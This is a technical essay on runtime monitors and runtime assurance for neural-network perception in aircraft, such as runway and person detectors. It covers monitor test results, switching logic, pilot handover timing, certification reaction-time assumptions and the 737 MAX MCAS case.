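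Valentin and colleagues try to make the numbers interpretable, which boxes do not do. Their network divides the image into 256 patches and describes each one with 384 numbers, which the researchers break down into combinations of 512 recurring patterns. The images come from four sources with different visual styles. The researchers classify patterns that appear about equally often in all four sources as content, such as runway edges and threshold markings, and patterns concentrated in one or two as style, such as the colours of a particular satellite service. The network placed about 82% of its weight on content.

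Their monitor rejects an image unless it finds enough of 34 selected patterns. Given a random image with a runway and a random image without one, it scores the first higher 96% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. However, the researchers had cropped the images without a runway to exclude every runway corner. They also counted any image with a runway as one the monitor should accept, even if the network had put the corners in the wrong place. The test therefore shows that the monitor can detect whether a runway is in view, which is easier than determining whether the aircraft should trust the network's answer.

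A geometric check tests the output more directly. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (August 2025) adapts a method that GPS receivers use to detect a faulty satellite. The software finds the aircraft position that best fits the predicted runway points, then measures how much the points still disagree with the runway's known shape. In a simulated fault that put the far end of the runway 184 metres in front of its true position, this disagreement clearly separated faulty cases from normal ones. The check cannot detect an error that moves all the points consistently, because they still match the same runway seen from a different position.

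Other monitors compare successive images and raise an alarm if a detected object jumps or flickers. They need rules specific to each application, such as a limit on how fast a runway can move across the image.

### Predicting an exit

The monitors described so far mostly respond once a limit has been crossed or an answer looks wrong, but a pilot needs some warning before then. Warning limits provide this for a single quantity such as height. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* proposes training a monitor to predict from a sequence of observations whether the system is about to leave its domain.

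*Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) describes how a decision tree, a model that classifies its input through a series of yes-or-no questions, can detect that a system has left its domain. The developers run the system in a simulator, where a formal rule marks when it leaves its domain. The rule can use facts that the real system could not observe, such as the exact density of the fog. The developers then train the tree to reproduce the rule's results from the observations that would be available in operation. They can also search the simulator for cases that the tree gets wrong and use them to improve it.

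The monitor could detect combinations of conditions that nobody thought to write down as a range. But it is itself a learned component, and the evidence for it covers only what the simulator can produce. The case study in *Runtime Monitors* is about driving, so it is little help in estimating how many seconds of warning a pilot would get.

### DLR's flight test

DLR flew its person detector at Cochstedt airfield in October 2022 and published the final account in 2025. A six-rotor drone followed the same waypoints on twelve flights and recorded 6,993 images. The tests used mannequins so that the drone did not have to fly over people. Torens and colleagues picked 587 of the images at random and marked the mannequins in them by hand, making 684 marks in all.

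Six flights stayed within the domain's ranges for height, speed and camera angle. On the other six, the team deliberately broke at least one limit by flying at heights of 10, 15 or 80 metres, flying at 15 metres per second, or tilting the camera 45 degrees. A detection counted as correct if the area shared by its box and the true box was at least half the total area the two boxes covered.

| Images | Precision: share of detections that were correct | Recall: share of people found |
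|---|---|---|
| All labelled images | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Only those inside the domain | 0.96 | 0.87 |

Across all the images, the detector missed about 335 of the 684 people. Inside the domain it missed 13%, which is still a lot for a function that checks whether a landing pad is clear. The detector processes up to 15 images a second, and the aircraft could hover for a few seconds to give it more chances to detect a person. That helps less than the number of images suggests, because a person who blends into the concrete in one image probably does so in the next.

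The improvement is large and comes from real flights, but it also reflects how far outside the domain the drone flew. The flight above the 50-metre height limit was at 80 metres, and the tilted flights were at 45 degrees, against a limit of 10. The test therefore supports having limits but does not show that these are the right ones. Precision and recall also exclude the images that the filter discards, so they do not measure what is lost by discarding them.

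For the last flight, the team put three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate a sensor fault. The drone kept to its permitted height, speed and angle, so there was no violation for the ODD monitor to detect. Brightness, saturation and entropy were also much the same as on the normal flights. But the edge measure had a maximum of 0.01 with the tape and a minimum of 0.1 without it, so any threshold between the two would have separated the blurred images perfectly. This shows why an aircraft needs more than an ODD monitor, though the test covered one fault at one severity over a plain background, and milder blur would fall closer to the normal range.

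Torens and colleagues tested whether filtering improves the answers. All twelve flights took place at one site, and the monitors were not connected to the autopilot, so no alarm changed what the drone did. The detector and its monitors also shared hardware, while a certified system would probably need to run them separately.

### The runway experiment

Dario and colleagues counted both kinds of mistake. They trained a runway detector on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 others, some from outside the cone. Each image contained one runway. They scored the monitors with three metrics, all as shares of the total number of images:

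- **Safety gain:** the answer is wrong and the monitor rejects it.
- **Residual hazard:** the answer is wrong and the monitor accepts it.
- **Availability cost:** the answer is right and the monitor rejects it.

The first two add up to the detector's error rate without a monitor. The table gives the results per 1,000 images, and its last two columns can be calculated from the others.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | False alarms among rejections | Errors among accepted images |
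|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 202 | 0 | – | 20.2% |
| ODD | 46 | 156 | 159 | 78% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 41 | 161 | 150 | 79% | 19.9% |
| OMS | 40 | 162 | 66 | 62% | 18.1% |
| ODD and OMS | 74 | 127 | 203 | 73% | 17.6% |
| All three | 97 | 105 | 311 | 76% | 17.7% |

Together, the three monitors reject 97 of the 202 wrong answers, but they also reject 311 right ones. Of the 592 answers that remain, 105 are wrong. The monitors therefore reject 408 answers, about two-fifths of the total, and reduce the error rate only from 20.2% to 17.7%.

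Rejecting 408 of the 1,000 images at random would remove about 82 wrong answers, only 15 fewer than the three monitors removed. The OMS monitor is the most selective, since 38% of the images it rejects are errors, almost twice the overall rate. The OOD monitor adds nothing to the other two by this standard, because only about 23 of the further 131 images it rejects are errors, roughly as many as random rejection would catch.

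Dario and colleagues point out that the monitors' combined gain is nearly the sum of their separate gains, and they take this as a sign that the monitors catch different problems. That may be true, but three independent random filters would overlap about as little. It is easier to accept their conclusion that the availability levels they achieved are too low for safety-critical use.

The ODD monitor did far worse here than at Cochstedt. The detector was right on about 78% of images outside the cone and 80% inside it, so enforcing the boundary removed few errors. This is probably because the cone describes a normal approach, and a runway does not become much harder to find just beyond it. DLR's worst images came from well beyond the limits. An ODD monitor improves the error rate only if the detector gets worse outside the boundary, though it still keeps the function to conditions that the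 evidence covers.

### How the test affects the numbers

Three choices in the runway experiment make its results hard to apply to an aircraft. The first is the detector, a reduced version of the YOLOv5 model that the team chose for speed and tuned for only 20 passes through the data. A better detector would make fewer errors, but false alarms would then make up a larger share of the monitors' rejections. In this test, the monitors rejected 48% of wrong answers and 39% of right ones. At those rates, if the detector made only 20 errors per 1,000 images, the monitors would reject about 10 wrong answers and 382 right ones, so more than 97% of rejections would be false alarms. To be useful with a very accurate detector, a monitor has to reject far fewer right answers.

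The second is the overlap threshold. Dario and colleagues required an overlap of 0.7 rather than the more usual 0.5. A box of the right size fails at 0.7 if it is shifted sideways by 18% of its width, while at 0.5 it can be shifted by a third. Some of the 202 errors would therefore count as correct in most other studies. For landing, though, even the stricter threshold may be too lenient. Valentin and colleagues note that a distant runway may be less than ten pixels wide, and that an error of more than two pixels can put the estimated position off by hundreds of metres.

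The scoring also treats a missing answer like a misleading one. The detector's recall was 0.781, so it failed to match the runway in 219 of every 1,000 images, which is not quite consistent with the 202 errors in the safety metrics. Its precision of 0.869 implies about 118 wrong boxes per 1,000 images, so in at least 100 images it marked nothing. A landing system would detect a missing box without a monitor, so perhaps half of the errors would not mislead it.

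The third choice is to score each image separately. An airliner takes about 75 seconds to fly from the far end of the cone to the near end, so the system gets many images of the same runway. If false alarms occurred at random, the system could ignore isolated ones and respond only to several in a row. With all three monitors, five false rejections in a row would then happen less than 1% of the time. But a runway with unusually pale concrete looks pale throughout the approach, and the monitor might reject every image of it. The published false-alarm rates therefore do not show whether the function would be interrupted briefly on most approaches or lost completely on some of them.

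The OOD results suggest that some false alarms depend on the runway. Dario and colleagues give the example of cutting 1% from each measure's distribution. Even if they cut 1% from both ends of all four distributions, the monitor should reject at most about 8% of images like those in training, yet it rejected 19% of the test images. One possible reason is that 22 runways are too few to show what runways usually look like. The test also included images taken from outside the cone, and the team had removed such images from training.

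These results are difficult to check against other work. *LARD 2.0* (2026) finds that studies of vision-based landing usually rely on private data or a single simulator and rarely describe their operational design domain in detail. Dario and colleagues published their code and used a public dataset, but their images also came from a single synthetic source, Google Earth Studio.

### Damaged images

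In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues altered the 2,212 test images with five effects at three levels of severity. The position data stayed the same, so the ODD monitor could not detect any change. The table shows some of the results per 1,000 images.

| Images | Wrong answers | OOD monitor rejects: wrong / right | OMS monitor rejects: wrong / right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 202 | 41 / 150 | 40 / 66 |
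| Medium fog | 261 | 199 / 587 | 57 / 86 |
| Medium frosted blur | 386 | 60 / 134 | 62 / 108 |
| Medium defocus blur | 421 | 421 / 579 | 94 / 116 |
| Severe noise | 816 | 816 / 184 | 47 / 85 |

The OOD monitor catches every error under defocus blur and severe noise, but only because it rejects every image. In seven of the fifteen conditions it rejected at least 98% of the images. Rejecting so many is right for severe noise, since the detector is usually wrong. Dario and colleagues argue that heavy rejection is acceptable more generally because such damage is rare in practice. That is reasonable for a faulty camera, but fog is common at many airports. Medium fog raised the number of errors only from 202 to 261, yet the monitor rejected 587 correct answers.

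Frosted blur is more worrying because at medium severity it nearly doubled the number of errors, yet the OOD monitor rejected almost exactly the same number of images as it had without damage. The blur evidently changed something that the detector depends on but the four measures do not capture. Even together, the OOD and OMS monitors missed 275 of the 386 errors.

The OMS monitor was the most selective on ordinary images, but it missed 769 of the 816 errors under severe noise. Dario and colleagues attribute this kind of failure to the monitor's dependence on the network, because whatever disturbs the network's internal values also disturbs the monitor. Another possible factor is that the boxes apply to detections, so the monitor may have little to check when the network detects nothing.

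### Why unusual and wrong are different

Out-of-distribution (OOD) monitoring rests on the assumption that a network works on images like those in its training data and fails on others. Guérin and colleagues tested this assumption on 27 sets of unusual images and two types of network, using a hypothetical monitor that perfectly identified images from outside the training distribution. Even when the unusual images showed kinds of object that the network had never learned, and so could not classify correctly, the monitor missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most tests, because those errors were on ordinary images. In tests with images altered by brightness changes, blur or deliberate manipulation, it missed more errors and also rejected many correct answers.

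An unusual input does not always cause an error, since the network may not depend on what is unusual about it. For example, a runway detector that relies mainly on edges and markings may give the same answer when the whole image has a strange colour cast. Familiar inputs can also cause errors. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) lists three reasons that come from learning itself: the chosen type of model may be unable to fit the task exactly, the training data are only a sample, and training may stop short of the best fit.

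The task can also be ambiguous. About 64% of the images that Valentin and colleagues used come from airports with parallel runways, where two or three runways can appear in the same picture. Nothing in such a picture is unusual, but it doesn't show which runway the pilot intends to use. The researchers had to add a small coloured square to the image to indicate the intended runway to the network.

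There is also no natural line between usual and unusual inputs. Guérin and colleagues give the example of a classifier that was right on 94% of test images. When they brightened the images in steps, its accuracy fell to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. Somebody has to decide which step counts as out of distribution. Guérin and colleagues conclude that developers should judge monitors by whether they reject the network's errors, and *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) uses the same standard. This is a better test, but it depends on having the right errors in the test data.

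These tests leave out the case of the airliner descending through 300 feet towards a wet runway. The aircraft is inside the cone, so the ODD monitor accepts it. The glare covers only a small part of the image, but the OOD monitor averages brightness over the whole image, so glare over 2% of it can raise that average by at most 0.02. The damage in the second experiment affected whole images, so even its best results are weak evidence of how well a monitor would detect such localised glare. An OMS monitor might respond to the changed runway edge, but a displaced edge can look much like a real one, and if both edges shift consistently, the geometry check passes as well. An independent position source could still reveal the error if it were accurate enough. Otherwise, only the pilot can detect it, by looking out of the window without an alarm to prompt them.

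## Warning, switching and handing over control

The third premise is that the pilot learns in time that the function has stopped and takes over while the aircraft is still controllable. Both depend on what the onboard systems do in the few seconds after a monitor detects a departure from the domain.

### The runtime assurance architecture

Runtime assurance lets an aircraft use a function that nobody can fully verify in advance, as long as trusted equipment can switch it out before it does harm. The standards body ASTM (2021) describes the architecture in its standard F3269-21. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, explain the reasoning behind a draft of it, and trace the idea to a 1998 proposal for upgrading control software while it was in use. The architecture has five parts:

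- The complex function performs the task but lacks the evidence that normal certification requires. In the running example, this is the camera-based landing guidance.
- The input manager checks incoming data for consistency before the trusted parts use them.
- The safety monitor compares the behaviour of the function, or of the whole aircraft, with limits that the developers set beforehand.
- The switch controls whose commands reach the aircraft.
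- The recovery function keeps the aircraft safe once the complex function is out.

Under ASTM's approach, the monitor disengages the complex function and starts the recovery function if it detects that the complex function is misbehaving or driving the aircraft towards an unsafe state. Dutle, Muñoz and Crespo (2024), at NASA, use the term "simplex architecture" for the basic form of this arrangement, in which a trusted controller replaces an untrusted one. They see it emerging as a way to bring learned software into aircraft.

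The trusted parts, which are the monitor, switch and recovery function, need the development level that the task itself would require. If wrong landing guidance could be catastrophic, they must all meet level A, but the neural network need not. The recovery function may do less than the function it replaces, for example by only climbing away, but it has to work wherever the complex function operates. Developers therefore check that each operating condition has a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can deal with it. Where either is missing, they must add it or prohibit operation in that condition.

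This scheme is hard to apply to pilots because its development levels, such as level A, are for hardware and software. Nagarajan and colleagues describe an autopilot that keeps learning in flight, with an automatic recovery function as its first backup and the pilot as its second. The pilot can disconnect the autopilot or take the yoke. In their example from experimental flying, a safety pilot is the catch-all recovery function. That arrangement works for flight tests, but it may not suit other flights because a test pilot is watching for misbehaviour and expects it. Nagarajan and colleagues leave the special problems of piloted operations to later work.

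The initial savings are also small. Peterson, DeVore and colleagues (2020), in *Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes*, a report for NASA, counted the software assurance activities for an air taxi's automatic landing function. The conventional process required 880 and runtime assurance 848, a reduction of under 4%. The larger benefit comes with later updates, because developers can change the complex function without verifying the monitor again. In one scenario, this cut the activities for an update by up to a factor of seven. The count does not include the effort of determining the monitor's limits, which Peterson and colleagues expect to be substantial.

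### When the monitor has to switch

A monitor must act before the aircraft is in danger, because recovery takes time and space. In research for the US Air Force, John Schierman and colleagues therefore defined three nested safety regions, which Peterson and colleagues explain step by step.

- **Type I** contains every state that the developers have defined as safe, with a margin for errors in measurement and modelling. The aircraft must never leave it.
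- **Type II** contains the states from which the recovery function can bring the aircraft to a stable condition within a set time T, without leaving Type I on the way.
- **Type III** contains the states from which the aircraft will stay in Type II for the next τ seconds, whatever the complex function commands. The interval τ must be longer than the longest gap between two of the monitor's checks.

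The monitor switches to the recovery function as soon as it detects that the aircraft is outside Type III. Even if the aircraft left that region just after the previous check, it is still in Type II, from which the recovery function can save it.

Suppose a drone is descending at 3 metres per second and must not go below 20 metres, and its recovery controller can slow the descent by 1.5 metres per second every second. Stopping takes 3 metres, so at this speed Type II begins at 23 metres. If the monitor checks once a second, a faulty function could accelerate the drone downwards at the same rate for a full second between checks. In that second the drone would descend 3.75 metres and reach 4.5 metres per second, and it would then need another 6.75 metres to stop. Type III therefore begins at 30.5 metres. With ten checks a second, it would begin at about 23.6 metres.

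The same calculation defines a "controllable aircraft" exactly. If alerting a pilot and waiting for a response takes five seconds, the drone descends 15 metres before it starts to slow down, so Type II begins at 38 metres. At 30 metres, the automatic controller can still control the drone, but the pilot cannot. A handover is safe only if the aircraft is still inside the region calculated for whoever is taking control.

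The method requires the danger to depend on something the monitor can measure, such as height, speed or bank angle. In the airliner example, the danger is the distance between the real runway and the one the network reports, and a monitor without an independent position source cannot measure it. Peterson and colleagues also require developers to look for faults that could disable the monitor and the complex function together. If the monitor examines images from the same camera as the network, a camera fault could do this.

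Torens and colleagues note that F3269-21 gives only generic guidance on the thresholds and sets no requirements on when or how to switch. Switching early leaves some of the function's abilities unused. In *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023) treat switching as an optimisation problem in which the switching logic must keep the aircraft safe and, within that limit, maximise performance.

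### Switching back

Once the aircraft has returned to normal conditions, the system could give control back to the complex function. If the system uses the same threshold to take control away and to return it, control may switch back and forth with every gust when a drone hovers near that threshold. Engineers call this chattering, and they usually prevent it by using two separate thresholds. For example, the system might take control from the function below 31 metres and make the function available again only above 35 metres, after ten seconds without an alarm.

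Chattering, or rapid switching back and forth between two controllers, causes wear on the aircraft. When the pilot is the recovery function, every switch is also a handover between the pilot and the autopilot. A pilot who has just taken the controls can easily lose track of who is flying if the autopilot takes them back. It therefore seems sensible to return control to the autopilot only when the pilot deliberately hands it back, even if the first switch was automatic.

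It is less clear whether the function should be allowed back at all. EASA anticipates that designers will meet its risk-mitigation objective by having the system "passivate" the learned component, so that its output no longer has any effect, and switch to a recovery system. Torens and colleagues ask whether the component may be reactivated afterwards or must stay off. If it must stay off, a function that often leaves its domain would rarely be available. Its developers would have to make it more reliable, provide a backup that is nearly as good, or restrict where operators may use it.

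When a function can be switched back on probably depends on why it left its operational design domain. If a drone climbed too high, the operator can tell from its height when it is back in range. If a monitor raised an alarm because of the network's internal values, the end of the alarm doesn't prove that the cause has gone, since nobody knows what it was. The time available also matters. In cruise, a crew can spend several minutes checking that a function is working again, but late in an approach there is no time for a second change of control, so the function should stay off until the aircraft has landed or climbed away.

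Graceful degradation avoids some of these abrupt changes. The function loses its abilities in stages, each with some warning, so the pilot sees performance decline before losing the function altogether. A landing system might first stop steering and only draw the runway on a display, then remove the drawing. But each stage is another mode for the pilot to recognise, and a system with two intermediate stages has four possible states.

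### What the aircraft can do after an exit

Giving control to the pilot is one of several possible responses, and designers can combine them.

| Response | What happens next | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress the output | The rest of the system continues without the function's answer | A missing answer can look like a reassuring one |
| Warn only | The function continues until the pilot acts | A wrong output keeps its effect in the meantime |
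| Hold or go around | The aircraft hovers, or climbs away from the runway | Battery or fuel limits how often this is possible |
| Switch to a simpler controller | Another system continues the task, or ends it safely | It needs sensors and limits of its own |
| Give control to the pilot | The pilot flies by hand or selects another automated mode | It takes the most time and depends on the pilot's readiness |

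The first weakness matters for DLR's person detector. If the monitor removes the detector's boxes from the picture, an unchecked landing pad looks the same as an empty one, so the display has to show that the check is unavailable. Torens and colleagues draw the monitor's results onto the picture so the pilot can tell the two cases apart. They also propose disabling the automatic landing.

An air taxi can also hover and look again, fly to another pad or ask a remote pilot for help. But an attacker who caused false detections at many pads at once could leave aircraft with nowhere to land, a point Torens and colleagues credit to their reviewers. An airliner cannot hover, and its nearest equivalent is the go-around.

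Different exits from the operational design domain call for different responses. Ancel et al. (2024) describe a NASA design in which one function tracks the risk of several hazards, such as loss of navigation or flying too close to an obstacle. A separate function ranks the available manoeuvres and triggers one, either automatically or through the pilot. To keep the aircraft from reaching a populated area, DLR's cargo-drone project ALAADy uses the most drastic response and ends the flight if the aircraft leaves its permitted area.

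The order of the responses makes a large difference to how hard the backup pilot's task is. If the runway guidance fails at 300 feet and control passes straight to the pilot, the pilot has to take over successfully within seconds. If the aircraft first starts an automatic go-around, the pilot takes over in a climb and probably has minutes to work out what happened. This requires a go-around that does not depend on the failed function.

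### What automatic landing does about failures

Conventional automatic landing has faced the same problem, because a pilot who takes over below a certain height is unlikely to succeed. A fail-passive system leaves the landing to the pilot after a failure, so crews using one in fog may continue below a decision height, often 50 feet, only if they can see enough of the runway. At a normal descent rate of about 12 feet per second, they are then about four seconds from touchdown.

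Fail-operational systems use an alert height instead, typically 100 or 200 feet, about 8 or 16 seconds before touchdown. If one of the redundant channels fails above this height, the crew breaks off the approach. If a channel fails below it, they continue, because the remaining channels can complete the landing. A channel that fails on average once in 10,000 hours has about a one in two million chance of failing in a particular 16 seconds. Designers judged this a smaller risk than asking a pilot to take over in fog at 60 feet, so they chose not to rely on the pilot as backup in the part of the flight with the least time to respond.

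That calculation works only if the channels fail independently, and copies of one network do not, so three copies of the runway detector do not make a fail-operational system. A designer would need a second source of guidance, such as radio beams or an accurate satellite position, that fails for different reasons. But the camera is attractive mainly at airports without radio beams, so the second source may be missing where airlines most want the function.

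Without one, the camera system can be fail-passive at best, and even that requires a monitor that detects when the system leaves its operational design domain. If the network reports the runway 20 metres to the left of its true position and no alarm sounds, the autopilot steers smoothly towards the wrong place. The system is then neither fail-passive nor fail-operational, because it hasn't detected the failure.

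### How early the warning has to come

If the response does depend on a pilot, the warning has to come early enough for everything that follows. Let v be the speed at which the aircraft approaches the boundary. Five delays pass before it stops approaching: the monitor detects the trend, the alert appears, the pilot recognises what it means, the pilot acts, and the aircraft responds. The warning distance is the speed multiplied by their sum:

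d = v × (t_detection + t_alerting + t_recognition + t_action + t_response).

The table applies this to a drone descending at 3 metres per second. The times are illustrative assumptions, and the human ones are the least certain.

| Step | Assumed time | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1.0 s | 3.0 m |
| Alerting | 0.5 s | 1.5 m |
| Recognition | 3.0 s | 9.0 m |
| Action | 1.5 s | 4.5 m |
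| Aircraft response | 2.0 s | 6.0 m |
| Total | 8.0 s | 24.0 m |

DLR's person detector has a domain of 20 to 50 metres. If the drone descends from the top of that domain at 3 metres per second, the warning has to come at 44 metres, after only two seconds. At 3.75 metres per second, the warning distance equals the full 30 metres of the domain, so any faster descent would begin with the warning already on.

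The formula assumes full speed until the end of the last step. A drone that slows down steadily over two seconds covers 3 metres in that time instead of 6, so 41 metres would be enough, and the other 3 are a small margin. But the formula also assumes that the function does nothing worse than continue at the same speed. Under the Type III rule, the function might accelerate to 4.5 metres per second during the one-second detection time. With the same delays and braking, the warning would then have to come at 53 metres, which is above the top of the domain, so by that standard a pilot could not serve as the recovery function for this descent.

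A fixed warning height suits only one speed. A warning set at 25 metres would give 1.7 seconds at 3 metres per second, well short of the eight-second total delay. A better rule is to divide the remaining distance by the closing speed and warn when the result falls below the total delay. The alarm would then stay silent in level flight at 25 metres. The same rule works for other boundaries. A drone flying towards the edge of the permitted area at 10 metres per second, for example, would need 80 metres of warning.

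When the aircraft leaves the operational design domain suddenly, the pilot can't be warned in advance. Height changes gradually, but a camera can lose the runway in a single image when the sun comes out from behind a cloud. The alert can then come only after the exit, so the pilot's whole response takes place outside the domain. The automated function, or a simpler system, has to keep the aircraft safe until the pilot has responded.

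### What the pilot needs to know

Objectives EXP-05 to EXP-07 in EASA's 2024 concept paper call for the monitor to check inputs, outputs and confidence. Under EXP-19, users should receive information about unsafe operating conditions so that they can take corrective action "in a timely manner". EASA does not specify a time in seconds, so each developer has to justify one.

The final rules may word these duties differently. EASA wrote NPA 2025-07 in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include human oversight and, as part of it, the ability to interrupt a system so that it stops in a safe state. An aircraft in flight has no such state unless a pilot or another system is ready to fly it, so a stop button is useful only with a recovery function. EASA seems aware of this, since its September 2026 paper lists alerting, override and recovery together as parts of a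 workable human role.

DLR's proposal for its person detector is an attempt to meet EXP-19. A warning light comes on when the monitor rejects images, and a counter shows how many it has rejected in total and in the last 30 seconds. The pilot can always see the camera picture and check the pad personally. The picture also shows the current height, speed, camera angle and position status.

The pilot can notice the light quickly, but the counter is better suited to deciding whether to abandon a mission than to taking over in a hurry. At the maximum rate of 15 images a second, 30 seconds produces 450 images. Eight seconds of continuous rejection, which is all the time available in the example above, would bring the counter to only 120. Rejections scattered over 30 seconds could give the same count and might need no action. The pilot also has to compare the displayed values with the domain's limits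 to find which limit the drone has broken.

A handover alert should make three things clear to the pilot. The first is which condition the aircraft has violated, because the pilot should descend if the aircraft is too high but may need to climb away if the camera is blinded. The second is what the function has stopped doing. If the camera guidance drops out but the autothrottle keeps working, a pilot who thinks both have stopped will work against the autothrottle. A pilot who wrongly thinks the autothrottle is still on may let the speed fall. The third is the state of the aircraft: its bank, speed and trim, and how far it has drifted. The pilot needs this because the function may have been wrong for several seconds before the alarm, and the switch to manual control can cause a jolt.

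The crew of the airliner at 300 feet would not have time to read all that. The alert would have to begin with the action, such as a spoken "go around", and show the cause on a display that the crew can read during the climb. The pilot should be able to see the aircraft's state on the instruments already in use, provided the failed function does not also drive them. If the display still shows the runway where the network wrongly placed it, the pilot takes over with the same wrong runway position as the autopilot.

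Torens and colleagues add that pilots need training for exits from the domain, and that several warning levels before the boundary would give them more time and a better understanding of the situation.

### How false alarms weaken the warning

The 44-metre warning would sound on every landing, because the drone has to descend below 20 metres to reach the pad and so leaves the detector's domain as planned. After a few dozen landings, the pilot would have learned to ignore the warning. The system therefore has to distinguish unplanned exits from planned ones, where another means of checking the pad is ready.

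False alarms have a similar effect, which human-factors researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Suppose a landing function gets into danger on one approach in 10,000, and its monitor always detects this but also gives a false alarm on one approach in 100. Only about 1% of alarms are then real. A pilot who flies 300 approaches a year will hear about three false alarms a year and a real one about every 33 years. Such a pilot could reasonably make a habit of first checking whether an alarm is real. Monitors tested on images so far have had false-alarm rates far above one in 100, although those rates are per image, not per approach.

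If this habit makes the drone's pilot spend three more seconds checking, the total delay rises from 8 seconds to 11 and the warning distance from 24 metres to 33, which is more than the whole height of the domain. The designer can move the warning earlier, but earlier warnings are triggered by more descents that would have stopped anyway, so the share of unnecessary alarms rises and the pilot has more reason to check.

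Ignoring isolated rejections adds little delay, since five images at 15 a second take a third of a second, during which the aircraft descends one metre. However, it removes only random false alarms. Separating mild cautions from urgent warnings can protect the urgent ones, as long as the monitor can distinguish the two.

An automatic go-around does not depend on the pilot believing the alarm. Each false alarm then causes an unnecessary go-around instead of only taking the pilot's attention. At one false alarm per 100 approaches, an airport with 600 landings a day would have six of these go-arounds a day, each putting an aircraft back into busy airspace close to the ground.

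## How much time pilots are assumed to need

Even a pilot who gets a clear warning and a controllable aircraft needs time to respond, and the fourth premise is that this time is available. The human delays in the drone example were assumed, as are those that airliner manufacturers use, but the manufacturers' figures come from the aviation authorities.

### Recognition time and reaction time

The American rule on autopilots, FAA's *14 C.F.R. § 25.1329*, requires that a malfunction not cause hazardous loads or a hazardous change of flight path, assuming the pilot starts to correct it "within a reasonable period of time". The rule does not put a number on that period. FAA's advisory circular *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014) gives specific times as part of one acceptable way to comply.

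The circular divides the pilot's response into two periods. Recognition time runs from the failure to the moment when a pilot could be expected to see the need to act. Reaction time runs from then until the pilot begins the recovery.

| Phase of flight | Assumed reaction time |
|---|---|
| Climb, cruise, descent and holding | 3 seconds |
| Manoeuvring | 1 second |
| Approach | 1 second |
| Last part of the landing, for example below 80 feet | None |

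The equivalent guidance in EASA's *CS 25.1321 Arrangement and visibility* has the same values. Neither authority lists a value for take-off. The FAA (1968) was already using the three-second delay when few airliners could land themselves.

Recognition time depends on the kind of fault. In a "hardover", the autopilot suddenly drives a control as far as it can. Pilots recognize it from the aircraft's motion or an alert. The assumed recognition time should normally be at least one second, and the total assumed time is then at least four seconds in cruise and two on approach.

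In a "slowover", the aircraft drifts gradually, and the pilot recognizes the fault when the deviation shows on the instruments. In cruise, the manufacturer can assume that the altitude alert reveals a drift up or down. If the alert sounds after 200 feet and the aircraft is sinking at 300 feet per minute, the three seconds begin 40 seconds after the fault. A sideways drift may go unnoticed for much longer. On an instrument landing approach in a strong wind gradient, the FAA considers one dot on the deviation scale a reasonable point for the pilot to recognize the fault.

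This last criterion works because the scale shows the aircraft's position relative to a radio beam, which an autopilot fault does not move. With camera guidance, if the cockpit display uses the same wrong runway position as the autopilot, the needle stays centred and the pilot cannot reach the recognition point using the instruments.

The reaction times also depend on how attentive the pilot is assumed to be. The one second allowed on approach is for a pilot who is carefully monitoring the aircraft, as a supervising pilot should be. A backup pilot with other duties could respond as slowly near the ground as a pilot in cruise. The FAA bases its criteria for using autopilots on experience with traditional systems and warns that novel functions may need additional criteria.

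### How test pilots apply the values

A test team simulates a failure under the least favourable combination of weight, balance, speed, altitude and thrust. After the recognition point, the test pilot waits for the assumed reaction time and then recovers the aircraft. The aircraft passes if the pilot can return it to a normal attitude by hand without a dangerous manoeuvre or excessive force on the controls.

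On approach, the team also measures how far the aircraft deviates, because this helps determine the lowest height at which crews may use the autopilot. A simple model shows how strongly that height depends on the assumed delay. Suppose a fault accelerates the aircraft downwards at a constant rate a, and after a total delay t the pilot pulls up with acceleration b. The height lost relative to the intended path is

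h = ½ × a × t² × (1 + a/b).

The first part, ½at², is the height lost during the delay, and the rest is lost while the pilot stops the extra descent. If a is 0.2 g and b is 0.5 g, roughly the most that the FAA accepts for this manoeuvre, the aircraft loses 18 feet with a two-second delay and 113 feet with a five-second delay, because the loss grows with the square of the delay.

On approaches without vertical guidance, the minimum height for using an autopilot that is not fail-passive is typically 50 feet or twice the height loss, whichever is greater. Crews could use this autopilot down to 50 feet if the assumed delay is two seconds, but would have to disconnect it at about 225 feet if the delay is five seconds.

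In such a test, the pilot knows that a failure is coming and waits a prescribed number of seconds before acting. The test can therefore show that the aircraft is recoverable after two seconds, but not that an airline pilot would respond within that time. The FAA does expect the safety assessment to identify which assumptions about recognition need checking with pilots. How well manufacturers do this became a central question after two Boeing 737 MAX accidents.

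### What MCAS did

The 737 MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, in redesigned housings. Boeing found that these pushed the nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A wing stalls if this angle becomes too large. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), conventional software that moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down.

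According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), MCAS worked only in manual flight with the wing flaps fully retracted. It became active when the measured angle of attack exceeded a threshold that depended on the aircraft's speed relative to the speed of sound. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS did not compare them, so a high reading from the one in use could activate it.

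The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with the electric trim switches on their control wheels. If the measured angle was still high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later. To stop it for good, they had to set two cutout switches, which also disconnected their own electric trim. They then had to trim the aircraft by turning a wheel by hand.

### The response that Boeing assumed

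Boeing classified an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two levels below catastrophic, because it expected pilots to notice the turning trim wheel, the changing flight path or the heavier control column, and to counter the stabiliser's movement with the column or the trim switches. If the movement continued, Boeing expected them to recognise a runaway stabiliser and follow the procedure, which ends with the cutout switches.

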